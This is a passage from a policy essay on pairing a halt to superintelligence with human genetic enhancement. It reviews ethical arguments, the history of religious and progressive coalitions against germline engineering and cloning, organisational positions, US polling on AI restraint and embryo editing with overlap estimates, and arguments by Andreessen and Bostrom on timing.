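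Bostrom and Ord consider four possible reasons not to raise human intelligence. Evolution might already have found the best level, but it selected for reproduction in a world without writing, where food was scarce and a baby with a large head could kill its mother. Adjusting to cleverer people would be difficult, but society would have to adjust only once and would keep the benefits. People might have no duty to have better-off children instead of other children, but those already alive would benefit from the cures that cleverer children discovered. The last reason is that enhancement might be risky. Anticipating part of the case for the two-part plan, Bostrom and Ord argue that enhancement could reduce overall risk by helping people notice and counter threats to civilisation that nobody yet understands.

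Bostrom and Ord also offer a thought experiment, the double reversal test. A poison that nobody can remove gets into the water supply and causes mild brain damage, so everyone takes a gene therapy that raises intelligence just enough to compensate. Years later the poison begins to disappear, and people will become smarter than they were before the poison unless somebody adds more. Hardly anyone would want to add more. They conclude that the enhanced state is better than the original one, and that people should have been willing to choose it even without the poison.

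The test is effective against the worry that smarter people would be more bored or more competitive. It is less effective against Habermas, who objects to one person designing another even if the results are good. Bostrom and Ord leave open whether such moral constraints exist. They also concede in a footnote that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain an optimum. The test therefore supports selecting embryos for a few extra IQ points more strongly than it supports the plan, which needs about the largest change anyone has proposed.

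### How far the same reasons apply to AI

Sandel's complaint about mastery fits AI developers fairly well, but it also fits many other engineers, and it gives no reason to halt superintelligence in particular. The argument from inequality supports breaking up monopolies, taxing AI companies or sharing their profits. Someone who holds it might be satisfied with full-speed development under fairer ownership.

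Habermas's argument has a closer parallel in AI development. Although training a model is different from designing a child, the developers of a superintelligence would be making an irrevocable decision for everyone, one that most people would have no chance to contest. Someone who objects to parents having that sort of power over one child has at least as much reason to object to a company having it over everyone.

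Fukuyama's argument could lead a person to support a halt but reject the rest of the plan. If machines could displace human nature and enhancement could change it, stopping both would preserve it. The plan's advocates would have to persuade this person that a halt can't last forever.

None of these four arguments depends on AI causing extinction, which is the main reason Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt. A person can therefore support or oppose a halt regardless of how many of the arguments they accept.

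The reversal test also applies to AI restraint. Many supporters of a halt don't want to make existing AI systems less capable, so they too must explain why the present level is the right one. They can appeal to risk, since human extinction would be a far greater loss than slower medical progress. Opponents of enhancement can also appeal to risk, but it is harder to argue that making children more intelligent would cause human extinction.

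### Precaution in two directions

The precautionary principle is a rule for acting on serious threats before the evidence is complete. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. Campaigners often prefer a stronger version, which requires anyone introducing a new technology to show that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that this version gives no guidance when every option, including doing nothing, carries a serious risk.

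Both halves of the plan concern changes that are hard to reverse. An error in an edited embryo could pass to all the descendants of the person it becomes, and nobody could undo it. But it would spread only one generation at a time, so doctors could notice the harm, stop editing and perhaps treat the people affected. Ordinary embryo selection introduces no new genetic variants. If MIRI is right, a misaligned superintelligence would leave nobody to correct the mistake. Precaution therefore seems to count more heavily against superintelligence than against enhancement.

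Someone who fears superintelligence more might then accept enhancement as the smaller risk. If a world with a halt still has a 1% chance of AGI each year, as supposed earlier, its chance of getting through a century without AGI is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If enhanced people removed the danger in year 40, the world would only have to get through those 40 years, and its chance would be 67%. A person who believed both figures would need to expect a great deal of harm from enhancement to reject a gain of 30 percentage points. But a person who thought governments could enforce a halt perfectly and permanently would expect no such gain, and could consistently apply precaution to both technologies. So the disagreement depends largely on how reliable people think a halt would be.

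### Aversion to "playing God"

People might oppose both technologies for the same reason, a feeling that some powers don't belong in human hands. Waytz and Young (2019), in *Aversion to playing God and moral condemnation of technology and science*, tried to measure this feeling in seven studies of American adults recruited online. In some, participants rated how far a practice involved playing God. In others, a scale measured their general aversion by asking whether they agreed with statements such as "playing God is morally wrong".

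| Study | Participants | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 164 | One group rated 19 scientific procedures for playing God, and another rated the same procedures for moral acceptability | Correlation of −0.50 between the two ratings |
| 2 | 365 | The same people rated four practices on both questions | Correlations of −0.45 for genetically modified organisms, −0.43 for vaccines, −0.25 for autonomous military drones and −0.17 for technologies that warm the climate |
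| 3 | 304 | Completed the aversion scale and made decisions about government funding | More averse people gave less to the National Science Foundation (β = −0.30) and more to the Department of Defense (β = 0.21) |
| 4 | 275 | Divided 30 cents among a stem cell charity, a charity against gun violence and themselves | More averse people gave less to stem cell research (β = −0.13) |
| 5 | 306 | Divided 30 cents between two charities fighting vitamin A deficiency, one of which used genetically modified rice | More averse people favoured the other charity (β = −0.13 for the rice charity) |
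| 6a | 494 | Compared an established procedure with a new one that reduced its risks | On seven-point scales, the new one scored higher for playing God (3.36 against 3.09) and lower for acceptability (5.08 against 5.26) |
| 6b | 903 | Made the same comparison, or compared an old and a new way of sentencing drug offenders | The new scientific procedure scored higher for playing God (3.77 against 3.51), but the new sentencing practice didn't (2.64 against 2.66) |
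| 7 | 890, of whom 743 entered the analysis | Wrote about somebody playing God or about cooking a meal, then rated the 19 procedures | Acceptability averaged 4.06 or 4.04 after writing about playing God and 3.82 after writing about a meal |

Waytz and Young found the attitude among both liberals and conservatives, and religious belief didn't explain the results in most of the studies. This helps explain how a secular progressive and an evangelical could share an aversion to genetic engineering. In the rice study, however, the link was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for religion and politics together.

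The evidence that the same attitude underlies opposition to advanced AI is much weaker. None of the studies asked about superintelligence. The nearest item was the autonomous drone, for which ratings of playing God had a correlation of −0.25 with acceptability. They therefore account for only about 6% of the variation in acceptability, compared with 20% for genetically modified organisms. People more averse to playing God also wanted to give more money to the military, which is some evidence against the idea that they favour restraint in general.

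The phrase may also stand for different worries. According to *Navigating the ‘moral hazard’ argument in synthetic biology’s application*, people often mention specific risks when researchers press them to explain this objection to synthetic biology. So evidence of safety might change some minds.

Familiarity might soften other opposition. People in the last study judged science slightly more acceptable after recalling an instance of playing God. If aversion fades as a technology becomes ordinary, opposition to embryo selection could weaken over the decades the plan needs. But people may also get used to increasingly capable AI, and a halt that relied on aversion would lose support at the same time.

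### Rifkin's 1983 appeal

In June 1983 the activist Jeremy Rifkin persuaded religious leaders to sign a resolution against engineering the human germline, which they wanted Congress to prohibit. Christianity Today's *Diverse Christian Leaders Unite against Genetic Engineering* (1983) put the number at about 60, including Jerry Falwell of the conservative Moral Majority and Jim Wallis of the left-leaning Sojourners. A theological letter from the same campaign, quoted by the Center for Genetics and Society, urged people to oppose germline engineering as they opposed "the threat of nuclear extinction".

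Rifkin's own arguments were largely secular. He asked why engineers who cured diabetes or sickle cell anaemia would not go on to correct short sight and left-handedness. He also feared that reducing genetic diversity might eventually lead to human extinction. The left–right alliance against enhancement thus once appealed to the risk of extinction, which now motivates enhancement's best-known advocates.

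Its members didn't all agree with what they had signed. The resolution covered cures as well as improvements, but *Clergymen Ask Ban on Efforts To Alter Genes* (Hilts, 1983) reported that the Moral Majority's spokesman would accept genetic engineering to eliminate Tay-Sachs disease. Rabbi Wolfe Kelman, head of the Rabbinical Assembly, also made an exception for curing a known disease, but James Draper, president of the Southern Baptist Convention, did not. The Association for Retarded Citizens, as it was then named, opposed any restriction that might stop research into cures, so not all disability organisations were on Rifkin's side either.

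Congress didn't pass a ban. In 1985 the committee that reviewed gene therapy proposals for the National Institutes of Health (NIH) said it would not consider germline alteration for the time being, but would consider treatments for living patients. The more moderate signatories had wanted something close to this policy, but scientists had their own doubts about safety and might well have adopted it anyway. Rifkin tried again in 1995 with a religious campaign against gene patents. A year later, the legislation he had promised had not appeared, according to BioCentury's *Rifkin weaves a new tangled web* (1996).

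### The anti-cloning coalition of 2001 and 2002

The next alliance came much closer to success. After two scientists and the leader of a religious sect announced that they were trying to clone people, Representative Dave Weldon proposed to ban both cloning for birth and the cloning of embryos for research. Scientists who broke the law would face ten years in prison and a $1 million fine (Willing 2001, *Odd Mix of Activists Stands Together against Cloning*). The House passed the bill in July 2001 by 265 votes to 162 (NIH, *Cloning*).

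Most Democrats voted against the bill. But Fox News' *Biotechnology Debates Reveal Political Fault Lines* noted that Bernie Sanders, then an independent congressman, joined the conservative Republicans Tom DeLay and Dick Armey in supporting it. The Washington Examiner's *Strange Clonefellows* counted 21 supporters who had voted for abortion rights at least 75% of the time.

Feminists feared a trade in women's eggs and wombs, while their anti-abortion allies objected on religious grounds, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Odd-Couple Pairing in US Cloning Debate*. Judy Norsigian, co-author of the feminist health book *Our Bodies, Ourselves*, told Congress that she still supported abortion rights. In The Nation's *Fusion Biopolitics*, Rifkin argued that both sides valued life for its own sake and not for its usefulness, but he admitted that neither was entirely comfortable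 with the other.

In January 2002, Rifkin published a statement in which 68 people, mostly on the left, supported a total ban on cloning. Their support did not last long. *Sins of Petition*, an American Prospect article hostile to the ban, reported that the political theorist Benjamin Barber couldn't remember signing and that the historian Howard Zinn regretted it because he hadn't understood the issues. Planned Parenthood, the Sierra Club and the National Organization for Women stayed out of the dispute. The Center for Genetics and Society circulated a milder petition for a moratorium on research cloning, but the sociologist Herbert Gans withdrew from it after abortion opponents used it for their own campaign. Michael Walzer, the editor of Dissent, decided that the petition had brought him too close to Senator Sam Brownback, the ban's Senate sponsor.

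Negotiations collapsed in June 2002 without the vote Brownback wanted, and the Senate did not act on any cloning bill before that Congress ended. Kass's Council on Bioethics was similarly divided. Its members unanimously recommended a permanent ban on cloning for birth, but ten wanted a four-year moratorium on research cloning and seven wanted to let it proceed under regulation. Kass and Fukuyama were among the ten and Sandel was among the seven, so even people who shared philosophical objections to enhancement disagreed about embryos. The House passed a ban again in 2003, the Senate again did not act, and the United States still has no federal statute against human cloning.

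Nearly everyone in Congress opposed cloned babies, but Weldon's supporters rejected a narrower ban because it would permit research cloning, and defenders of research rejected his broader one. Supporters of AI restraint could deadlock in the same way if they agreed about superintelligence but disagreed about limits on weaker systems. Opponents of enhancement eventually got more from the 2015 rider on germline editing, a few lines in a spending bill, than from either alliance.

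### Where four organisations stand

The Ethics and Public Policy Center in Washington draws on Judeo-Christian moral thought, but a secular reader could accept much of its case against embryo screening. Brown, a fellow there, says in language close to Sandel's that screening would turn parents from recipients of a gift into "consumers looking for a product made to order". The center has been less specific about AI. Its president, Ryan Anderson, and its fellow Carter Snead signed a statement in Rome in October 2025 that AI must serve humanity and respect human dignity (Ethics and Public Policy Center, *EPPC President Ryan T. Anderson and Fellow Carter Snead Sign Groundbreaking AI*, 2025), which a developer could agree with while continuing to train larger models.

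The Heritage Foundation, a much larger conservative think tank, also publishes attacks on embryo screening. *The False Promise of Polygenetic Risk Scores and Genetic Screening* complains that reproduction is becoming "another domain for enhancement and selection". *The Dark World of Custom-Ordered Children* adds that genetic tests identified the tallest sibling in only 25% of families. That is still better than chance, because the families in the 2019 study had about ten adult children each, and guessing would have been right about 10% of the time. Heritage has also published "The MAHA Case for Advanced Genetic Editing", so it isn't hostile to all genetic technology.

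Heritage seems unlikely to back a halt. It published *Technology and the Human Person* (Swanson and Richards, 2026), which supports using AI and bioscience to improve people's lives and warns policymakers against the temptation to propose "something—anything" about AI. Heritage included its usual notice that the views may not be its own.

The Institute for Family Studies is more useful to supporters of a halt, since it endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Its technology work has focused on AI companies and children's screen use, and its position on enhancement is less developed. But Michael Toscano, who accused Silicon Valley of transhumanism, also co-wrote a 2025 manifesto, "A Future for the Family", with authors from Heritage and the Ethics and Public Policy Center. The manifesto warned that new technology threatened to make the family biologically unnecessary. Toscano would probably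 object to any enhancement that began in a laboratory.

The Center for Genetics and Society wants a permanent ban on heritable editing. In a 2023 article excerpted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *Center for Genetics and Society advances ‘progressive’, ‘techno-pessimist’ argument against human germline*, it discussed such editing together with AI and criticised the investor Marc Andreessen's enthusiasm for AI. But the center doesn't appear to have asked governments to prohibit superintelligence, which would go well beyond scepticism about technology companies.

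Of these four organisations, only the Institute for Family Studies clearly fits P2. The other three oppose at least some genetic enhancement but don't back a halt, so the halt's organisers would lose little by offending them. Those three could still block enhancement from outside the coalition, as the gene therapy societies are trying to do.

Sanders may be a more serious obstacle, because he is the leading sponsor of the American bill against superintelligence. One way to turn an edited stem cell into a child would be cloning, which involves moving the cell's nucleus into an egg. In 2001 Sanders voted to make human cloning punishable by prison. He may have changed his mind since, but the plan's supporters would need to find out before relying on him to back both the AI halt and human enhancement.

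## What polls show about support for each half and for both

Churches, unions and think tanks often take positions that many of their members don't share, so P2 needs a separate test on voters. If most people who want a halt would also forbid enhancement, a politician who proposed both might lose their support for the halt. Recent polls on AI are plentiful, but polls on enhancement are older and patchier. Most polls on either subject come from the United States. Pollsters usually ask about only one of the two, so estimating how many people would accept both means combining surveys of different people.

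### Two polls on prohibiting superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute published one poll with its Statement on Superintelligence and a later one with the Pro-Human AI Declaration. For the first, the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. According to the firm's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents read that "superhuman AI" means systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is close to the usual definition of superintelligence. They also read that supporters expect enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks.

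Thirty per cent said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. Transformer reported that another 34% would allow it only after confirmation that humans could control it and make it safe. Sixteen per cent wanted companies to develop it through normal business or as quickly as possible. The 34% want roughly what the two-part plan needs, a prohibition that governments can eventually lift. The 30% would support the halt, but they would presumably see no point in raising a generation of enhanced people so that the halt could end.

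In Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, 73% of the same respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and 64% supported an immediate pause until developers could prove the technology safe. Some respondents seem to have agreed with almost any approach. Among those who scored lowest on a test of what AI can already do, 39% supported unrestricted development, although heavy regulation and an immediate pause were that group's two most popular approaches. Of all respondents, 67% expected somebody to develop superhuman AI, so many supporters of restraint must doubt that restraint will happen.

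The later poll, Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), surveyed 1,004 likely voters on 19 and 20 February 2026 and had a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points. In it, 69% agreed that governments should prohibit superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, while 9% disagreed and 22% did neither.

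An advocacy group can report its results honestly and still choose questions that favor its position. The 69% agreed with a principle that was presented without drawbacks or a rival policy. It is hard to disagree that a dangerous machine should be safe before anyone builds it, so their agreement may be weak evidence of how they would vote on a treaty that closed chip factories.

### Independent polls on the pace of AI

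Pollsters with no stake in the campaign have mostly asked about speed. In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% held that view, 19% were satisfied with the pace and 2% thought it too slow. In October, an AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) found 64%, 27% and 8% for the same three answers. Pew recorded 16% as not sure, while AP-NORC's three answers account for almost everyone, which probably explains why more people seemed content with the pace in October. In both polls, about two in three Americans thought AI was moving too fast, and that share hardly changed during a year of alarming news.

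Polls on AI policy find similar majorities. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) cites a March Ipsos poll in which 66% agreed that AI development needs to slow down. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 55% said slowing AI would be good, 13% said it would be bad, and the rest were unsure or didn't answer. In 2025, 69% told Quinnipiac University that the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI. A year later, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 68% thought the government had done too little and 8% thought it had done too much.

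These majorities are about as large as the ones the Future of Life Institute reports, which suggests that its samples weren't badly skewed. But according to the headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which reports a September poll, Americans want to slow development "but not stop it". So independent polls are much better evidence of public support for the mildest grade of AI restraint than for a halt.

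### How wording, costs and China move the answers

*The AI Safety Majority* (2026) provides the clearest evidence on how wording affects support. It reports a June 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute, which works for stronger oversight of AI, that asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. A ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe beat no regulation by 63% to 17%, but lost to mandatory safety and security standards by 66% to 21%.

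About two-thirds of the ban's supporters therefore seem to have preferred rules to a ban. In the same survey, support for banning local data centres fell less, from 57% to 38%, when voters could choose data centres with guardrails instead.

Yet 82% of the same voters agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. A voter can consistently hold both views if they accept somewhat stronger systems under strict standards but want companies to stop before superintelligence. Such a voter may object to a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted, because some existing models already exceed its limit on training. Voters seem to support the aim of such a treaty much more than its training limit.

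People also answer differently when a question mentions what they would give up. In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and only 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. But slower development is a small sacrifice compared with giving up advanced AI for decades. In Annenberg's spring survey, 57% expected AI to benefit medical research over the next ten years and 16% expected harm. In the October 2025 poll, 58% called ending disease, ageing and death a good reason to develop superhuman AI, while 66% called possible human extinction a good reason not to. Many respondents must accept both reasons, and a campaign against a halt would remind them of the cures they might lose.

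Competition with China seems to matter less to the public than politicians assume, at least when people have to weigh it against safety. When Reuters/Ipsos asked whether it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly or to stay ahead of the rest of the world, 73% chose safety and 23% chose staying ahead. But many people also want the United States to lead when they don't have to choose. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (June 2026) reported that 43% thought it extremely or very important for the country to lead the world in AI, while 22% thought it unimportant.

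An American halt without China would force voters to choose between stopping AI and competing with China, a choice most can otherwise avoid. In Pew's survey, 36% believed that China was more advanced in AI and 12% believed that the United States was. Some of the 36% might conclude that the race is lost and a treaty is the best remaining option, while others might want to speed up. A joint halt would be easier to defend, but in the AI Policy Institute's survey only 55% supported even the milder step of coordinating standards with other countries, and 26% opposed it.

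### Screening embryos is more popular than editing them

The most recent enhancement poll comes from the Ethics and Public Policy Center, which wants tighter rules. In 2025 it and the polling company YouGov surveyed 1,100 American adults, with extra respondents aged 18 to 45. Brown reports that four in five had at least some concerns about how people might use embryo screening, and only a small minority wanted to use the kind that companies now offer. He suggests that Congress could ban tests that purportedly predict an embryo's intelligence, or limit their sale and advertising.

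Harvard Medical School's *Study Reveals Mixed Public Opinion on Polygenic Embryo Screening for IVF* describes a survey published in 2024. Nearly three-quarters of respondents supported screening embryos for the risk of certain health conditions, even though nearly all had concerns. About one-third approved of predicting traits unrelated to disease. Harvard Medical School lists 12 such traits, from intelligence to skin colour, apparently in descending order of approval. If so, approval for predicting intelligence was probably somewhat higher than a third.

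Meyer and colleagues (2023) asked Americans whether they would use embryo screening, and whether they would use embryo editing, to improve a child's chances of getting into a top-100 college. Laboratory Equipment's *Survey* reports that 38% would use screening and 28% editing. The Progress Educational Trust, a British charity, gives 43% for screening and a third for editing in the same survey, perhaps because it counts people who were undecided. It also reports that 58% had no moral objection to screening, for medical or other traits, and 41% had none to editing embryos. These last two figures come closer to measuring toleration than figures on approval or personal use do.

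Pew Research Center's best-known survey on gene editing, *Public Views of Gene Editing for Babies Depend on How It Would Be Used* (2018), is now eight years old. In it, 72% of 2,537 adults thought it appropriate to change an unborn baby's genes to treat a serious disease the baby would have at birth, and 60% approved of reducing the risk of a serious disease later in life, which would include the dementia case. Only 19% approved of making a baby more intelligent, and 80% said that would take medical technology too far.

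Support for medical editing is also weaker than 72% suggests. When Pew asked about testing the technique on human embryos, which researchers would almost certainly have to do, only 33% called it appropriate. At least 39% of Americans therefore approved of the treatment but did not call the embryo testing appropriate. A campaign against germline editing could win over many of them by emphasizing that testing.

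Oddly, 28% would edit an embryo to help a child get into college, though only 19% approved of editing for intelligence. Views may have softened in the years between the surveys, or some parents may be willing to use a technology they disapprove of because they expect other parents to use it. In the 2018 survey, 58% thought it very likely that gene editing would increase inequality because only wealthy people could afford it. A parent with that worry has a motive both to oppose the technology and to buy it.

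Opposition to editing for intelligence didn't fall much in the preceding years. Pew Research Center's *U.S. Public Wary of Biomedical Technologies to ‘Enhance’ Human Abilities* reports that 83% said in 2014 that it took medical advances too far. Approval of editing to reduce disease risk was 46% that year and 60% in 2018. Pew warns against comparing the two surveys directly because it changed its methods and wording. Still, they give no sign that growing acceptance of medical editing makes people much more willing to accept enhancement.

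Support also depends on the size of the change. When Pew asked in 2016 about gene editing that would make people far healthier than any human known to date, 54% said this would take the technology too far and 42% found it appropriate. Respondents viewed more modest health gains more favourably. If people react to intelligence in the same way, support for a plan to have children seven standard deviations above average should be lower than the 19% who would accept a "more intelligent" baby.

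Somatic enhancement of adults avoids some of the objections to altering babies, and it is the route that church teaching most easily permits, but brain implants are also unpopular. In a Pew survey from November 2021, published in 2022, 56% of respondents thought that widespread use of computer chips in the brain to process information faster would be a bad idea for society, and 13% thought it would be a good one.

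Disapproval doesn't show that people would support a ban, and few pollsters have asked about a ban directly. In January 2016 the health news site STAT and the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that 83% of Americans thought it should be illegal to edit the genes of unborn babies to improve intelligence or physical traits. 65% said the same of editing to reduce the risk of serious disease, but in Pew's survey two years later, 60% called that use appropriate. Opinion rarely moves that far in two years, so much of the difference probably comes from the wording. Many people also knew little about the technology. In Pew's 2016 survey, 42% had never heard of gene editing for babies, and 40% weren't sure whether using it to reduce disease was moral.

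### Religion, party and country

Views on editing vary widely with religious commitment. Pew counts people as highly committed if they attend services at least weekly, pray daily and say religion is very important to them. In 2018, 57% of this group approved of editing to treat a disease present at birth, compared with 82% of people with low commitment. The gap was wider for testing on embryos, which 11% of people with high commitment and 55% of those with low commitment found appropriate. Among white evangelical Protestants, 11% accepted embryo testing, compared with 79% of atheists. This pattern fits the churches' strong objection to destroying embryos.

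However, religion can't explain most of the opposition to editing for intelligence. In 2014 regular churchgoers were more likely than others to say it went too far, but 83% of the public said so. Regular churchgoers make up well under half of the population, so most of the objectors must be less religious. Approval was also low at every level of scientific knowledge. Supporters of the plan therefore couldn't avoid this opposition by building a secular coalition for the halt.

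AI polls tend to report results by party, age and gender rather than by religious commitment. The party gap varies with the pollster and the question. The AI Policy Institute found that 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans would forbid companies to build smarter-than-human AI before they can control it. In Annenberg's survey, 80% of Democrats but 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. In Pew's June survey, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to want American leadership, by 54% to 34%.

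Almost anyone can agree with a statement about control, but answers to questions about government regulation or the pace of development depend more on ideology. The larger partisan gaps on those questions are probably a better guide to how each party's voters would react to a real bill. Still, half of Republicans is enough people that a halt needing some Republican votes in Congress could have support among those members' constituents, though Trump's opposition might well reduce it.

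The polls also disagree about whether younger or older people worry more about AI. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 or over. In Annenberg's, 47% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 30% of those 65 or over. AP-NORC also found more concern among the young. Annenberg used a probability-based panel, whereas the AI Policy Institute used panels that people choose to join, which are often less reliable for young adults. If Annenberg is right, support for AI restraint may not fall as older voters die, which would matter for a halt that has to last for decades.

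Outside the United States, most people also reject gene editing to make a baby more intelligent. Pew surveyed 20 places in 2019 and 2020 and found that a median of 14% considered this appropriate, while a median of 70% accepted editing to treat a serious disease at birth. India was an exception, with 64% in favour of editing for intelligence. The plan needs only one country willing to pursue enhancement, but this result doesn't show that India would do so. Its medical research guidelines prohibit germline editing, and public approval in a survey does not amount to a national programme.

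Pew didn't survey mainland China, whose cooperation a global halt would need. People there seem much more enthusiastic about AI than Americans are. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents and 39% of Americans agreed that products using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. The result gives no reason to expect Chinese citizens to demand a halt, though the Chinese sample over-represented educated city dwellers, and public opinion has less influence on policy in China.

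### How many people could support both

If a share *a* of the public backs one policy and a share *b* backs another, the share backing both is at most the smaller of *a* and *b*. It is at least *a* + *b* − 1, or zero if that number is negative, because only 1 − *a* of the public can back the second policy without the first. In the October 2025 poll, for example, 73% supported slow, regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause, so at least 37% must have supported both.

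If the two views are independent, meaning that a person's answer on one doesn't help predict their answer on the other, the share who back both is *a* × *b*. With 69% supporting a prohibition on superintelligence and 19% supporting editing to raise intelligence, between 0% and 19% back both, and the estimate assuming independence is about 13%. The table repeats the calculation for other views of enhancement, using the same 69%.

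| View of enhancement | Share who hold it | Lowest possible overlap | Overlap if independent | Highest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a baby for intelligence is appropriate (Pew, 2018) | 19% | 0% | 13% | 19% |
| Approves of embryo screening for traits unrelated to disease (Harvard, 2024) | About 33% | 2% | 23% | 33% |
| Would use embryo screening to improve a child's college chances (Meyer and colleagues, 2023) | 38% | 7% | 26% | 38% |
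| No moral objection to editing embryos (Meyer and colleagues, 2023) | 41% | 10% | 28% | 41% |
| No moral objection to embryo screening (Meyer and colleagues, 2023) | 58% | 27% | 40% | 58% |
| Editing a baby for intelligence should be illegal (STAT and Harvard, 2016) | 83% | 52% | 57% | 69% |

Even if every American wanted to prohibit superintelligence, no more than 19% could back both a prohibition and editing for intelligence, because 19% support the editing. If support for one is unrelated to support for the other, an estimated 13% back both. That estimate falls to 4% if only the 21% who prefer a ban to mandatory standards count as backers of the halt.

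P2 is therefore true of the public if enhancement means germline editing and opposition means disapproval. At least 50% of Americans, and at least 72% of the prohibition's supporters, would support the prohibition without approving of editing for intelligence. If the 2016 figure still holds, at least 52% of Americans, or three-quarters of the prohibition's supporters, would outlaw both superintelligence and editing for intelligence, however the two views are correlated.

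At most 42% of the public had a moral objection to embryo screening, and people who object to it don't necessarily want it banned. Between 27% and 58% would support the halt to advanced AI and have no moral objection to screening, so a politician who defended the halt without restricting American fertility clinics wouldn't necessarily divide its supporters. But most people have never had to vote on screening, and a campaign against it could change their minds. The enhancement plan also needs far larger gains than screening offers.

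The true overlap could be lower than the estimate that treats the two views as independent, if people who favour one policy tend to reject the other. Women, for instance, are more cautious about both technologies. In the October 2025 poll, women made up about 55% of those who would never allow superhuman AI or would allow it only once it was safe. If women are 51% of adults, about 69% of women and 59% of men held this view. In Pew's 2018 survey, 54% of women and 65% of men accepted editing to reduce a baby's lifetime risk of disease. Calculating the overlap separately for each sex and combining the results gives 37.7%, compared with 38.0% without the split by sex.

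Differences of that size between groups don't matter much. The overlap would fall well below the estimate that assumes independence only if a strong common attitude, such as distrust of new technology, influenced people's answers to both questions. Waytz and Young's studies of playing God offer little evidence that such an attitude extends to advanced AI. Other influences could raise the overlap. For instance, people who knew more about science were more accepting of medical gene editing, and people who knew more about AI were more worried about superhuman AI.

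### The limits of combining polls, and surveys that cover both subjects

The formula for the lowest and highest overlap is exact only when both shares describe the same people at the same time. The 69% comes from likely voters in 2026 and the 19% from all adults in 2018, months before the news of He Jiankui's edited twins. The 69% also has a 4.7-point margin of sampling error. Even on its own, that margin means the lowest possible overlap with people who don't object to screening could be anywhere from 22% to 32%.

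People also change their answers. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people twice, about four months apart. The correlation between their two answers was 0.64 on AI's likely effect on the country and 0.55 on building data centres in their area. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same relative position. National totals can stay steady while many individuals move in opposite directions, so a politician can't assume that the 69% would still be the same people a few years into a halt.

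A survey that put both questions to the same people would avoid some of these problems. Pew's 2021 survey came close because it covered both AI and human enhancement. But its questions about particular uses of AI concerned police facial recognition, social media algorithms and driverless cars, and its genetic question was about preventing disease. A person's opinion of driverless cars is weak evidence of whether they would support a ban on superintelligence.

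The October 2025 poll also asked about possible benefits of superhuman AI. 53% called "expanding human capabilities and consciousness" a good reason to develop it, and 23% called it a bad one. Since 64% of the same sample would never allow superhuman AI or would insist on safety first, at least 17% must have combined that caution with a favourable view of expanding human capabilities. The poll's phrase is vague, and respondents weren't judging a policy on genetics. But 53% is far more than the 19% who accepted editing a baby for intelligence, which suggests that many voters object less to greater human ability than to altering babies to get it.

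## Why supporters of enhancement divide over halting AI

P3 is the claim that most organised supporters of enhancement oppose a halt. These supporters run laboratories, invest in biotechnology or lobby Congress, which few of the voters in these polls do. Their opposition would be unsurprising, since people impatient for cures, longer lives and cleverer children may well be impatient for AI too. But transhumanists were also discussing how AI might kill everyone long before most politicians had heard of the idea. *Transhumanism and AI* sorts transhumanists into five groups by their attitude to AI. One group is the accelerationists, whose most influential figure is the investor Marc Andreessen, and another wants to slow or halt advanced AI.

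### The case against a pause

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that letting people die whom AI could have saved is "a form of murder". He thinks medicine is in the Stone Age compared with what people and machines could achieve together. He doesn't weigh these lives against the risk of extinction, because he rejects that way of thinking. His list of enemy ideas, quoted in 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder*, includes "existential risk" and the "Precautionary Principle".

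Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote *The Reversal Test* and co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, has made a more careful argument that accounts for the risk. In a 2026 working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, old age. He supposes that people now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence went well, they might live about 1,400 years, the life expectancy of someone who always kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If it went badly, everyone would die at once. If the chance of that outcome is *p*, building superintelligence raises their life expectancy whenever (1 − *p*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *p* below about 97%.

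That compares superintelligence now with no superintelligence ever, whereas the two-part plan would delay it. Suppose that people alive today each have a 1-in-40 chance of dying in any year without superintelligence. About 78% of them would still be alive after ten years, so as a group they would gain from a ten-year wait if it cut the risk from superintelligence from 50% to below about 37%. A 40-year wait is much harder to justify, because nearly two-thirds of them would die during it. Even if enhanced researchers then removed the risk, people alive today would gain from waiting only if the risk of going ahead immediately was above about 61%.

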